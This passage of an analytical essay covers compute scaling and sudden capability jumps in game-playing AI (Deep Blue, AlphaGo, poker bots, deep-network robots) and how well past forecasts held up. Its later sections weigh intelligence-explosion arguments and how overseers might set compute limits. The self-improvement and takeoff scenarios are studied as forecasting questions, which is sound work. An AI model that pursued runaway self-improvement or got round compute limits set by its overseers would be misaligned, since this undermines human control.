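Program C, the invented example of a jump, gained 20 points from each of its first two doublings of compute and 360 from the third. Several famous events in computer game-playing look like similar jumps. In some, the program improved smoothly and passed a particular opponent. In others, the system was almost useless below a certain size, or its programmers had found a better method. Only some of these events came from compute alone, so a compute curve can't predict all of them.

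### Overtaking a champion

Suppose a program starts 400 Elo points behind a human champion and gains 100 points a year, while the champion's rating stays the same.

| Year | Program's lead | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% |
| 2 | −200 | 24% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 200 | 76% |
| 8 | 400 | 91% |

The program improves at a steady rate, yet within eight years it goes from losing almost every game to winning almost every game. Its score rises fastest when the two players are about equally strong, so steady progress looks most dramatic around the time the program overtakes its opponent.

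Suppose the program gains 100 points per doubling of run-time compute. Buying a machine 256 times as fast provides eight doublings, and so the same 800 points, all at once. Spectators would see a hopeless challenger become a near-certain winner overnight, but anyone who knew the champion's rating and how the program's rating rose with compute could have forecast the result.

Chess and Go programs have improved more slowly in practice. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that chess programs gained an average of 38 points a year between 1957 and 2019, and that Go programs have gained an average of 84 a year since the 1970s. At those rates, a gain of 800 points takes about 21 years in chess and nine and a half in Go.

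Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in 1997. The research group AI Impacts notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that this win doesn't show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. In the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, the top machine rating didn't pass the top human rating until 2006. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in those records equal to more than ten years of earlier progress between 1984 and 2018, though it finds a four-year jump in 2008.

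### Strong chess without search

A system may also achieve almost nothing until it has enough compute, as Jones's Hex programs did on large boards. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, conclude that neural networks play strong chess without search only at sufficient scale. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in 10 million online games, which gave about 15 billion estimates, and trained networks to reproduce them. In a game, the network plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining any replies.

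| Parameters (millions) | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2007 | 85.5% |
| 136 | 2224 | 92.1% |
| 270 | 2299 | 93.5% |

These results show gradual improvement with no threshold. Going from 9 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 136 million added about 55 rating points per doubling, and the next doubling added 75. Each rating has a margin of error of about 15 points, so this small acceleration may be noise.

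With only 10,000 training games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, meaning they learned peculiarities of those games that didn't carry over to new positions. The problem disappeared with 100,000 games. A developer with only the smaller collection could have bought a machine to train larger networks and gained little from it.

The "grandmaster" label also depends on the opponents. The largest network was rated 2895 on the chess site Lichess when it played humans, but 2299 when it played other programs.

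### Robots that suddenly learn to walk

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to a real threshold in simulated robots. The robots receive no demonstrations and no reward for partial progress. They learn from their own exploration to reach whatever goal the experimenter sets. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near the goal. Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues tested networks with 4 to 64 layers, and with up to 1,024 in one maze.

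| Task | Score with 4 layers | Score with 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

Scores often jumped when the network reached a particular depth, such as 8 layers for the four-legged robot in the large maze and 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault the maze wall. On open ground, a 64-layer network took about seven times as long to train as a 4-layer one and scored 52 times as high.

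To find out why, Wang and colleagues let one network explore and record its experience, while a deep network and a shallow one learned only from the recordings. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but both did badly when the explorer was shallow. A deeper network therefore reaches more useful situations and learns more from them. These two effects reinforce each other, which may explain why the scores jump instead of climbing steadily. The scoring may also exaggerate the jumps, since a robot that gets halfway to its goal earns nothing.

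The leap would have been hard to forecast because the critical depth varied from task to task and the extra compute helped only when combined with the right method. Several standard learning algorithms gained nothing from more than four layers, and even the successful algorithm often did worse with deeper networks when it had to learn from a fixed set of recordings.

### Solved games

With enough computation, a program can play a game without error. Schaeffer's group, which built Chinook, announced in 2007 that it had solved checkers. The group worked backwards from finished games to find the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. It then searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached those positions. The proof shows that neither player can force a win, and a program that follows it can never lose. The calculations began in 1989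 and used dozens of computers. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a solution of Othello, which is also a draw with perfect play.

In Pearl's game, minimax went from chance level to perfect play when searching one more ply brought the end of the game close enough. Results in checkers did not leap when the game was solved, because Chinook was already stronger than any human in the 1990s and played almost perfectly. The solution added a guarantee of perfect play.

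A forecaster can predict this ceiling when a game has few enough positions for known hardware to handle. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions and Othello about 10²⁸. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰, so no foreseeable purchase of hardware would let a program solve it this way.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, which DeepMind said people had thought was at least a decade away. Progress looks gradual over a longer period, though it could still include a jump. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play in 2017.

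AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers a way to measure one. It divides the amount by which a new result exceeds the trend by the trend's yearly gain, which gives the size of the jump in years. A result ten or more years ahead of the trend counts as a substantial discontinuity. Go is not among the project's case studies, but DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo has ratings that allow a rough calculation:

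| Program | Processors | Graphics chips | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, a leading earlier program | 32 | 0 | 1929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |

The last row shows the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui. It was 1,211 points ahead of Crazy Stone, or about 14 years of progress at the average rate of 84 points a year. But much of that lead came from hardware that earlier Go programmers had never used. On a single graphics chip, AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 252 points, or three years of progress. The computer-go.info page *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that its records mix very different machines, including the two-core laptops at an event in November 2014.

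That comparison probably understates what the new method contributed, because Crazy Stone could not use graphics chips. If it had run on 1,202 processors instead of 32, at the 246 points per tenfold increase that Thompson and colleagues found across the history of computer Go, it would have gained about 390 points. That would have left a gap of more than 800 points, or roughly ten years. AlphaGo was between three and ten years ahead of the trend, depending on whether the calculation changes the method or the hardware first. Both figures are rough, since DeepMind's rating scale isn't the one behind the 84-point average.

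The trend had also begun to steepen before DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. In the preceding months, Facebook's Go program had climbed two or three amateur ranks with the help of neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen was improving for the same reason. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people, while most Go programs had one or two developers. The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether computer Go would have jumped at all if people had had an economic incentive to work on it. Earlier investment might have spread the same gain over several years.

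Adding hardware alone produced one large step in AlphaGo's ratings. Going from one graphics chip to two added 557 points, while going from two to eight added only 152. With one chip, the search was probably spending much of its time waiting for the neural networks. Nobody published ratings for less hardware than the one-chip system, so it is unclear whether the 557 points were a jump or the steep start of a curve with diminishing returns.

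Later progress owed less to hardware. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's neural-network chips, compared with 48 for the older version.

### Search in poker

For years, poker programs relied mainly on strategies calculated before the game. The kind of search that chess programs use fails in poker because the players can't see each other's cards, and the value of a move depends on what the opponent believes about the player's cards. Rock-paper-scissors shows the difficulty. If the opponent picks each option a third of the time, a program that looks one move ahead will rate rock, paper and scissors equally. It might therefore play rock every time, and the opponent would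 soon switch to paper.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University found ways around this. Their program Libratus recalculated its strategy for the rest of a hand as play went on, while ensuring that the opponent couldn't do better against the new strategy than against the original. In 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Their group's previous program, Claudico, had lost to professionals two years earlier.

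Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, looked only a few actions ahead. Where its search stopped, it assumed that every player could choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand, so it couldn't rely on opponents sticking to one strategy. Its training would have cost less than $150 at cloud-computing prices, and it played on two processors, while Libratus had used 100.

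In a 2024 talk, Brown said that letting a poker program search for about 20 seconds improved it as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Jones found a very different tradeoff in Hex, where ten times as much training was worth about fifteen times as much search. Brown's figure was presumably extrapolated from measurements, since nobody is likely to have trained a model that large. It also compares search with no search, whereas Jones compared different amounts of search in programs that already used it.

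A developer who gave one of the older poker programs more time per move would have seen little improvement, because most of its strategy was already fixed. The developer could reasonably have concluded that thinking time hardly helped in poker, but the next program benefited greatly from it.

### Hardware or methods?

If new methods cause most of the progress, a curve for one program will fail to predict most later progress. Estimates of the share due to new methods vary. Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. For chess and Go, the data were noisy but consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress.

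Thompson and colleagues found that across 31 chess programs, a tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in compute explained 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. In Go the gain was 246 points, but compute explained only 49 per cent of the variation. These percentages are not hardware's share of the progress, because newer programs had both faster machines and better algorithms, and a calculation that includes only compute also counts the gains from the algorithms. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

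In their results, the typical error around the historical trend line was about 180 points for a chess program and 400 for a Go program, so a forecast based on that line could miss by similar amounts. In Go, 400 points is more than the average gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

Running one program on different hardware better separates the effects of hardware and methods. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could search, to simulate slower machines. The program reached Kasparov's level, a rating of 2850, at the speed of a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to reach that level in 1997. Hippke estimates that better methods were worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. This advantage shrank on even slower machines, where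 no method can do much.

Hippke played the 1990s program Rebel 6 against a recent Stockfish, which won all 1,000 games, so the match couldn't show how large the gap was. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke instead compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, affordable desktop processors became about eight times as fast. Better methods were therefore worth five doublings of compute and better hardware three, so hardware contributed three eighths of the total, at least in the very fast games Hippke tested.

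Hippke's own estimate of hardware's share is 30 to 50 per cent. This is the 189 points that Stockfish 3 gained from eight times the compute, divided by the rating gap between the versions, which is 379 or 631 points depending on the source. But those ratings are meant to compare the versions on equal hardware, so the gap leaves out the gain from hardware. Adding the 189 points to the gap reduces hardware's share to between 23 and 33 per cent.

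There may be no single way to divide progress between methods and hardware, because each can make the other more valuable. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes running an old and a new engine on both old and new hardware. Suppose the old engine scores 2000 on the old machine and 2200 on the new one, while the new engine scores 2300 and 2800. The new machine then adds 200 points to the old engine's score and 500 to the new engine's. Hardware's share of the 800-point improvement can correctly be put at 25 or 62.5 per cent, depending on which engine is used to measure it.

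Of these events, compute alone clearly explains only overtaking an opponent after a large purchase of compute and taking the last steps to a perfect solution. Both are fairly easy to forecast. The robots' leaps also followed an increase in compute, but only with one kind of training, and nobody could have predicted the critical depth from the earlier scores. AlphaGo and the poker programs needed new methods as well as hardware. An agent forecasting only from its own compute curve could therefore predict when it would pass a rival, but it would underestimate the gains from a faster machine if it later found a better way to use that machine.

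## Did forecasts made before the hardware existed come true?

Designers of chess machines wanted to know when their machines would surpass a human rival. They had few chances to test them against the best humans, so, as Regan points out, they had to estimate in advance where the machines would stand on the human rating scale. In 1990 one team published an estimate for a machine about a thousand times as fast as its current one. Deep Blue, the successor to the team's 1990 machine, beat the world champion in 1997, but with a far lower rating than the team had calculated.

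### The 1990 forecast

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, *Scientific American*, 1990) forecast the strength of the planned successor to the chess machine Deep Thought. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second, and its results at that speed corresponded to a rating above 2600. The successor would search more than a billion positions a second and, "if the observed relation between processing speed and playing strength holds", would play at a level of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record.

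The article contains the numbers needed to reconstruct the sum. Each extra ply takes about six times the work and had been worth about 200 rating points:

1,000,000,000 / 750,000 ≈ 1,333

log 1,333 / log 6 ≈ 4.0 plies

2600 + 4.0 × 200 ≈ 3400

This is the same as 10.4 doublings at 77 points each.

The calculation relies on the gain of 200 points per ply continuing well beyond the depths at which anyone had measured it. The new machine was meant to search 14 or 15 plies in most positions, while the published fixed-depth matches between copies of one program stopped at nine plies. Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, show eight machine ratings plotted against search depth, with a "Deep Blue Target Zone" beyond them. Five of the eight ratings are for one machine, Belle, at depths of four to eight plies.

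The article also forecast, less precisely, that speed alone would let the machine seriously challenge the world champion, and that other planned improvements would let it win, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov thought that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He argued that the very best players could prepare to exploit a machine's particular weaknesses. His own record as a forecaster was mixed. In January 1988 he had said "No way" when asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought did so ten months later.

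### A rival forecast with half the slope

In *Speculation*, a section of the book *Parallel Computing Works*, Robinson (1995) also starts from Deep Thought and asks how strong a player engineers could build within five years. Robinson takes Deep Thought's speed as 500,000 positions a second. Doubling the speed every year for five years would multiply this by about 30, and running roughly a thousand processors together would multiply it by another 250, giving 3.75 billion positions a second.

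That is 12.9 doublings. Robinson counts only 40 points for each doubling above a rating of 2500, so together they add about 515 points and bring the rating to near 3000. Robinson's forecast is 400 points lower than the Deep Thought team's, even though it assumes a machine nearly four times as fast.

Robinson calls the 40 points "a naive extrapolation" of Thompson's results with Belle, but doesn't show the calculation. Belle had gained an average of about 95 points per doubling, more than twice as much. Robinson also warns that nobody knew how such a machine would do against the best grandmasters, whose deep positional play might defeat it.

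### What Deep Blue achieved

Three weeks after Deep Blue lost 4–2 to Kasparov in February 1996, Horgan (1996) asked the team in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* why the machine hadn't reached the 3200 rating they had predicted for 1992. Murray Campbell, a co-author of the 1990 article, replied that they had never predicted 3200 for themselves. He said that many people had misinterpreted a graph in the article, and that the team had qualified the prediction with "some very careful words".

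This defence is only partly convincing. The forecast was conditional, but the figure in the article's text was 3400, even higher than the one Campbell rejected. A conditional forecast also isn't much use to someone buying a machine unless it comes with an estimate of how likely the condition is, and the article gave none.

*IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that the version of Deep Blue that won the rematch in May 1997 had a theoretical peak of about a billion positions a second but a sustained speed of 200 million. The sustained speed is 8.1 doublings above Deep Thought's 750,000. From a starting rating of 2600, the Deep Thought team's slope of 77 points per doubling predicts a rating of about 3220 for this machine, and Robinson's slope of 40 predicts about 2920.

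Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. Hsu gives Kasparov's rating as around 2815, so Deep Blue performed at about 2875. Horgan had quoted a rating of 2800 a year earlier, which would put Deep Blue's performance at about 2860. Using Hsu's figure, the forecast from the 40-point slope was about 45 points too high, and the forecast from the 77-point slope was about 350 points too high.

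Six games give little evidence of a player's rating, as Hsu acknowledges. Deep Blue won two, lost one and drew three. With the correction for draws that Haworth applied to the Fritz matches, the 95 per cent range for its true expected score is about 31 to 86 per cent, which corresponds to a rating of 2670 to 3130. Even this range is rough, because the formula works poorly for so few games. The match therefore can't show whether Deep Blue was 100 points stronger than Kasparov or slightly weaker. But it counts against a rating of 3220, because a machine that strong would score 3½ points or fewer in under 2 per cent of such matches, provided that Kasparov played at his usual level.

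The two matches together show how noisy this evidence is. Deep Blue's score put it about 120 rating points below Kasparov in 1996 and 58 points above him in 1997. Its speed had only about doubled, from the roughly 100 million positions a second that Campbell mentioned in 1996. Neither slope predicts a gain of about 180 points from one doubling, so chance or changes to the program must explain much of it.

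### Why the forecast was too high

Some of the error came from the hardware, which reached a fifth of the planned speed, five years late. At 77 points per doubling, the missing speed accounts for about 180 of the 525 points between the forecast of 3400 and the result of 2875. Further work on the software could have made Deep Blue two to four times as fast, according to Hsu, but the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead.

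The rating scales also differed. Deep Thought's rating came from the US Chess Federation, while Deep Blue's 2875 is based on Kasparov's international rating. The 1990 article described 3400 as 500 points above Kasparov's record, which implies a record of 2900, but his international rating was about 2800. The American scale therefore seems to have run about 100 points higher at this level. Subtracting 100 points from the predictions for Deep Blue gives 3120 and 2820. The prediction from the steeper slope is still about 245 points too high, but the one from the shallower slope is now 55 points too low. The adjustment also weakens the evidence against the steeper slope, because a machine rated 3120 would do as badly as Deep Blue did in about 5 per cent of matches.

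Deep Blue differed from Deep Thought in more than speed. According to Discover's *Deeper Blue?*, grandmaster Joel Benjamin played Deep Blue almost every day before the rematch to find its weaknesses. Hsu designed the machine's revised chess chips to hold as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible and treated speed as secondary.

An accidental experiment suggests how much the design mattered. Early in 1997 a hardware bug slowed a single chip to about the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a PC. The chip still won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs. Hsu calculated with about 95 per cent confidence that it was 200 or more points stronger than they were, at least in games between machines. At Robinson's rate, it would take five doublings to add 200 points.

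Deep Blue performed 275 points above Deep Thought's rating, or about 375 after the correction for rating scales. Over 8.1 doublings of speed, that is 34 to 47 points per doubling, including gains from better chess knowledge. Speed alone probably contributed less, so Robinson's forecast of 40 points may have been close partly because it overestimated the gain from speed by roughly as much as the other improvements added.

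### Playing against a copy

The figure of 200 points per ply came partly from Belle's matches against itself, where gains can be larger than against other opponents. Two copies of a program share the same evaluation function, so they misjudge the same positions. If both misjudge blocked pawn structures, for example, neither can exploit the other's error. The copies differ mainly in search depth, so the deeper one gets the full benefit of searching further. A human opponent can aim for positions where searching one ply further hardly helps.

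For example, if doubling a program's speed adds 77 rating points in self-play, the faster copy scores 61 per cent against the slower one. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra search affects only half of the program's games against an equally rated human, and that its score in the others stays at 50 per cent. Its overall score rises to about 55.5 per cent, a gain of 38 points. A gain of about 77 points per doubling in self-play could therefore shrink to about 40 against people.

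Matches between different programs can mislead in a similar way. Deep Blue's chips scored 95 per cent over 40 games against the commercial chess programs, which put them 300 to 500 rating points ahead. Hsu thought this lead had "no bearing on the real playing strength", because the chips had repeatedly exploited the same serious weaknesses in their opponents' positional play.

Human opponents also adapt. In 1984 the chess master David Levy beat Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength, 4–0 by exploiting typical computer weaknesses. Kasparov was tied with Deep Blue after four games in 1996, then won the last two easily, much as he had predicted in 1990.

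Jonathan, a contributor to the Computer Chess Club forum, noticed that five losses by the commercial programs Fritz 6 and Junior 6 all involved closed pawn structures with the queens still on the board. From this handful of games, he guessed that if such programs played at a rating of 2700 on hardware running at 4 to 5.6 GHz, they might need 100 GHz to reach 2800. That would be a gain of 20 to 25 points per doubling of clock speed, well below the 70 that forum members usually assumed.

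Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, warned in a later forum discussion that matches between copies of his program could overstate or understate the value of another ply. Because the error can go either way, a forecaster can't correct for it by halving every self-play slope, and would need results against varied opponents.

### Other forecasts from the period

Monty Newborn had proposed a simpler rule in the 1970s, that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. The rule fitted programs searching four to six plies, but Belle's ratings grew more slowly at greater depths. Starting from Deep Thought's rating of 2600, the rule would have given Deep Blue about 3400, even at the speed Deep Blue actually reached. JayRod, who had also seen estimates of 60, 72 and 75 points, writes in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that Newborn still used 100 in a 2011 book.

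Another forecaster, in a forum discussion with Uski, assumed that each doubling of speed would add about 10 per cent less to the rating than the one before. To allow for the work that parallel processors waste, the forecaster treated 250 million positions a second as equivalent to 64 million on a single processor. The resulting forecast was a rating of 2763, about 110 points below Deep Blue's performance in 1997 but well inside the range of uncertainty.

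Levy (1986), *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, extended the trend in chess programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and predicted a program of world-championship strength in 1994, without counting positions. Deep Blue won its match three years after that date. The forecast was twelve years early by the stricter test of the Swedish ratings, in which machines passed humans in 2006. The trend combined the effects of better hardware and better programs, so it couldn't be used to predict how much a particular machine would add.

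### A bet about 2017

Later forecasters bet on how many Elo points a doubling of thinking time would add. In the forum thread *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Kai Laskos estimated the gain at about 70 points and predicted that it would be 50 in 2017. He had bet a bottle of champagne on 45, to be won by whoever was closer on 1 August that year.

The thread's data supported very different forecasts. According to *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, searching two plies instead of one had added 416 points, and searching 14 instead of 13 had added 105. The error on each gain was about 55 points either way. Laskos fitted two curves to the gains from the fourth ply onwards that matched the data almost equally well, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.91. At around 80 plies, one curve gave about 30 points per ply and the other about 102. Hyatt objected that even extrapolating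 from 20 plies to 40 was too speculative.

Engine tests suggest that the forecast of 50 points was about right for slow games but too low for fast ones. In fastgm's Komodo matches, published by October 2016, the gain fell from 144 points to 51 as the games got longer. In *How much elo is pondering worth?*, Laskos measured a gain of 70 points for another engine, Houdini 3, with four minutes for 40 moves. He extrapolated that the gain would be 55 points with 40 minutes and 45 with two hours. The bet, as he described it, didn't specify how long the games should be, so 45, 50 and 70 could all have been correct.

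Other estimates vary just as much. *the new chess world champion* (2014) says that the estimated gain from a doubling had fallen from 50 points to about 30. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, puts the gain for top engines at almost zero but gives no data. That is too low as a general claim, since Stockfish 14 gained 21 points per doubling in one-minute games even from balanced openings.

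In the discussion of fastgm's results, Laskos also predicted that Komodo would gain nothing from another doubling once it reached a rating of 3700 to 3800. He guessed that Komodo would have to search about twice as deep to get there with the same evaluation function. Another member pointed out that Stockfish 12 was already at about 3700 on eight processors by November 2020. Laskos then withdrew his general claims about the gain from doubling, because that gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. He wrote that such questions made sense "only in very well defined conditions".

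## Do steady rating gains mean that returns are diminishing?

The Deep Thought team used chess ratings to forecast how well one machine would play. Other writers have used the same ratings to argue about whether an AI system that redesigned itself would improve faster and faster. I. J. Good, the mathematician who proposed using the value of calculation to control chess search, thought it would. He wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

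The computer scientist Ed Felten questioned this in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre. Computing power had grown by about 60 per cent a year for decades, and chess algorithms had also improved exponentially. Yet the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years. If designing machines is like playing chess, Felten reasoned, a more intelligent machine would improve itself only slightly faster:

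rate of change of I = k log I,

where I is the machine's intelligence and k a constant. A machine with I = 1,000,000 would improve only twice as fast as one with I = 1,000. Over a time T, its intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line.

Felten found it very plausible that machine design works like chess, though he didn't claim to know. He thought that people who predict an explosion have to show why it doesn't work that way. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise argues that such predictions rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

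### Rating or strength?

Some of Felten's readers objected that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Playing strength therefore follows a power law in compute if Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and it grows exponentially if Elo rises linearly with time. Felten estimated the historical gain at about 50 points a year, which multiplies strength by 1.33 each year and by about 5,600 over thirty years.

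Felten replied in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by changing the scale. He considered Elo more natural because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 points wide. That is a weak reason, because the classes show which scale officials found convenient for sorting human players, not what a machine would gain from an extra 200 points.

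The choice of scale affects even Felten's own equation. If J = e^I, the equation becomes

rate of change of J = k J log log J,

and J grows faster than exponentially. The same machine's progress would be almost linear on one scale and faster than exponential on the other.

Neither I nor J becomes infinite in a finite time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that if two measures can only grow without limit together, either both become infinite in a finite time or neither does. Felten's equation therefore rules out a literal singularity, but whether it describes slow progress depends on the scale.

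Even measured by strength, chess shows diminishing returns to hardware. At 60 per cent a year, computing power grows about 1.3 million-fold in thirty years, while strength grew 5,600-fold. Strength grew only about 1.5-fold per doubling of computing power, and some of that growth came from better algorithms. In Jones's Hex experiments, by contrast, doubling the training compute multiplied strength by about 2.4. Steady Elo gains can therefore mean either diminishing or increasing returns in strength, depending on how many points each doubling of compute adds.

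Felten also expected chess ratings to level off within a few years, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a program faces a perfect player, draws the half of its games in which it makes no mistakes, and loses the rest. It scores 25 per cent, which puts it about 190 points below perfection. Felten used Regan's research to put perfect play at a rating of around 3600. Stockfish 12's rating of about 3700 in 2020 makes that estimate doubtful, though ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable.

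### Bounded and unbounded measures

One of Felten's readers argued that only the ranking of players is real and that any numbers attached to it are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but said that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. However, error rates are arbitrary in the same way.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) contrasts accuracy, which can't exceed 100 per cent, with the "number of nines" of reliability, which has no upper limit. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time has two nines, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has three. The paper also considers tasks with many steps, all of which must succeed. If the steps fail independently, the number of steps in the longest task that a system finishes half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate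 per step.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Nines | Steps in a task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 1 | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 2 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 3 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 4 | 6,931 |

All three columns describe the same improvement, but from one row to the next, the gain in accuracy shrinks tenfold, the number of nines rises by one, and the length of the task grows tenfold.

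Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a language model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. An extra nine, which is a tenfold cut in the error rate, would therefore take about three million times as much. The number of nines still rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, as Elo often does.

Which column matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within that period. This engineer will eventually see almost no difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible with a tolerable risk of error, and can keep benefiting from larger models.

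The same is true of Omohundro's chess robot. A cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so more compute would be almost worthless to a robot that plays only people. But in a winner-take-all contest against a rival engine, a small lead could be worth a great deal.

An overseer setting a limit on compute has to judge whether a system becomes dangerous once it can do some fixed task reliably, or whether the danger keeps growing with capability. In the first case, a limit may only delay the danger, because better hardware and algorithms will eventually bring the task within the limit. In the second, a limit can make a lasting difference.

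Neither ratings nor nines measure how much an extra point is worth to the agent, since that depends on its goal. In the debate about self-improvement, an extra point is worth however much it would speed up the next redesign. Chess ratings provide no information about this, because people designed the programs.

### Extrapolating trends or modelling causes

In the 2013 report that made returns on reinvestment the key issue, Yudkowsky treats chess as one growth curve among many. Exponentially more computing power gave chess programs linear gains in Elo. Intel's exponentially growing investment in research produced exponentially faster chips. Human evolution didn't need ten times as long for each new advance in intelligence. Since all three are true, Yudkowsky argues for working out the causes that could produce them all instead of picking one curve as the model for AI.

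He draws on the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve, but they had measured it while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank tolerated more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that predicting the effects of a new policy requires a model of the causes that the policy doesn't change.

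Yudkowsky uses the example of computer chips, whose speed doubled about every 18 months while human engineers designed them. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, each doubling would also double their working speed. The next doublings would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and infinitely many would fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that figure, but argues that progress should speed up substantially when researchers can make themselves think faster. A mind a million times as fast as a human could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if it still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

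Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows how a trend can mislead. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps from a pile of uranium and graphite. After each step, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Before the last step, Fermi said that the level would now keep climbing, and it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Someone who had only the earlier readings would have expected another plateau, but Fermi knew that each neutron would now lead, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron.

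In a 2008 exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson argued for forecasting from measured trends. He objected that causal theories are easy to invent and hard to check in unfamiliar situations, so forecasters should use ideas that have already worked in familiar ones. People who predict a project's length by imagining its details also tend to be too optimistic. They usually do better by asking how long similar projects took, because those times include delays from obstacles a planner wouldn't foresee.

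Hanson's best example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools were enough to outpace everyone else, this team should have done so, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

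Hanson expected rapid change because he extrapolated from past trends. He inferred from the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry that another shift in growth was likely within a century. The economy might then take between a week and a month to double.

Yudkowsky replied that people who extrapolate choose different trends. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the growth of computing power, Hanson used economic history, and one online commenter used failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case differed from AI because the tools' output fed back too slowly into the ability to make better tools. But he admitted that his own causal model gave only vague, qualitative predictions.

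Chess forecasts give Hanson some support. The Deep Thought team reasoned from causes and greatly overestimated Deep Blue's rating, while Levy extended a trend and forecast a date only three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But people designed the machines throughout that period, so neither forecast tested what would happen if machines took over the design work.

### Measuring the returns to research

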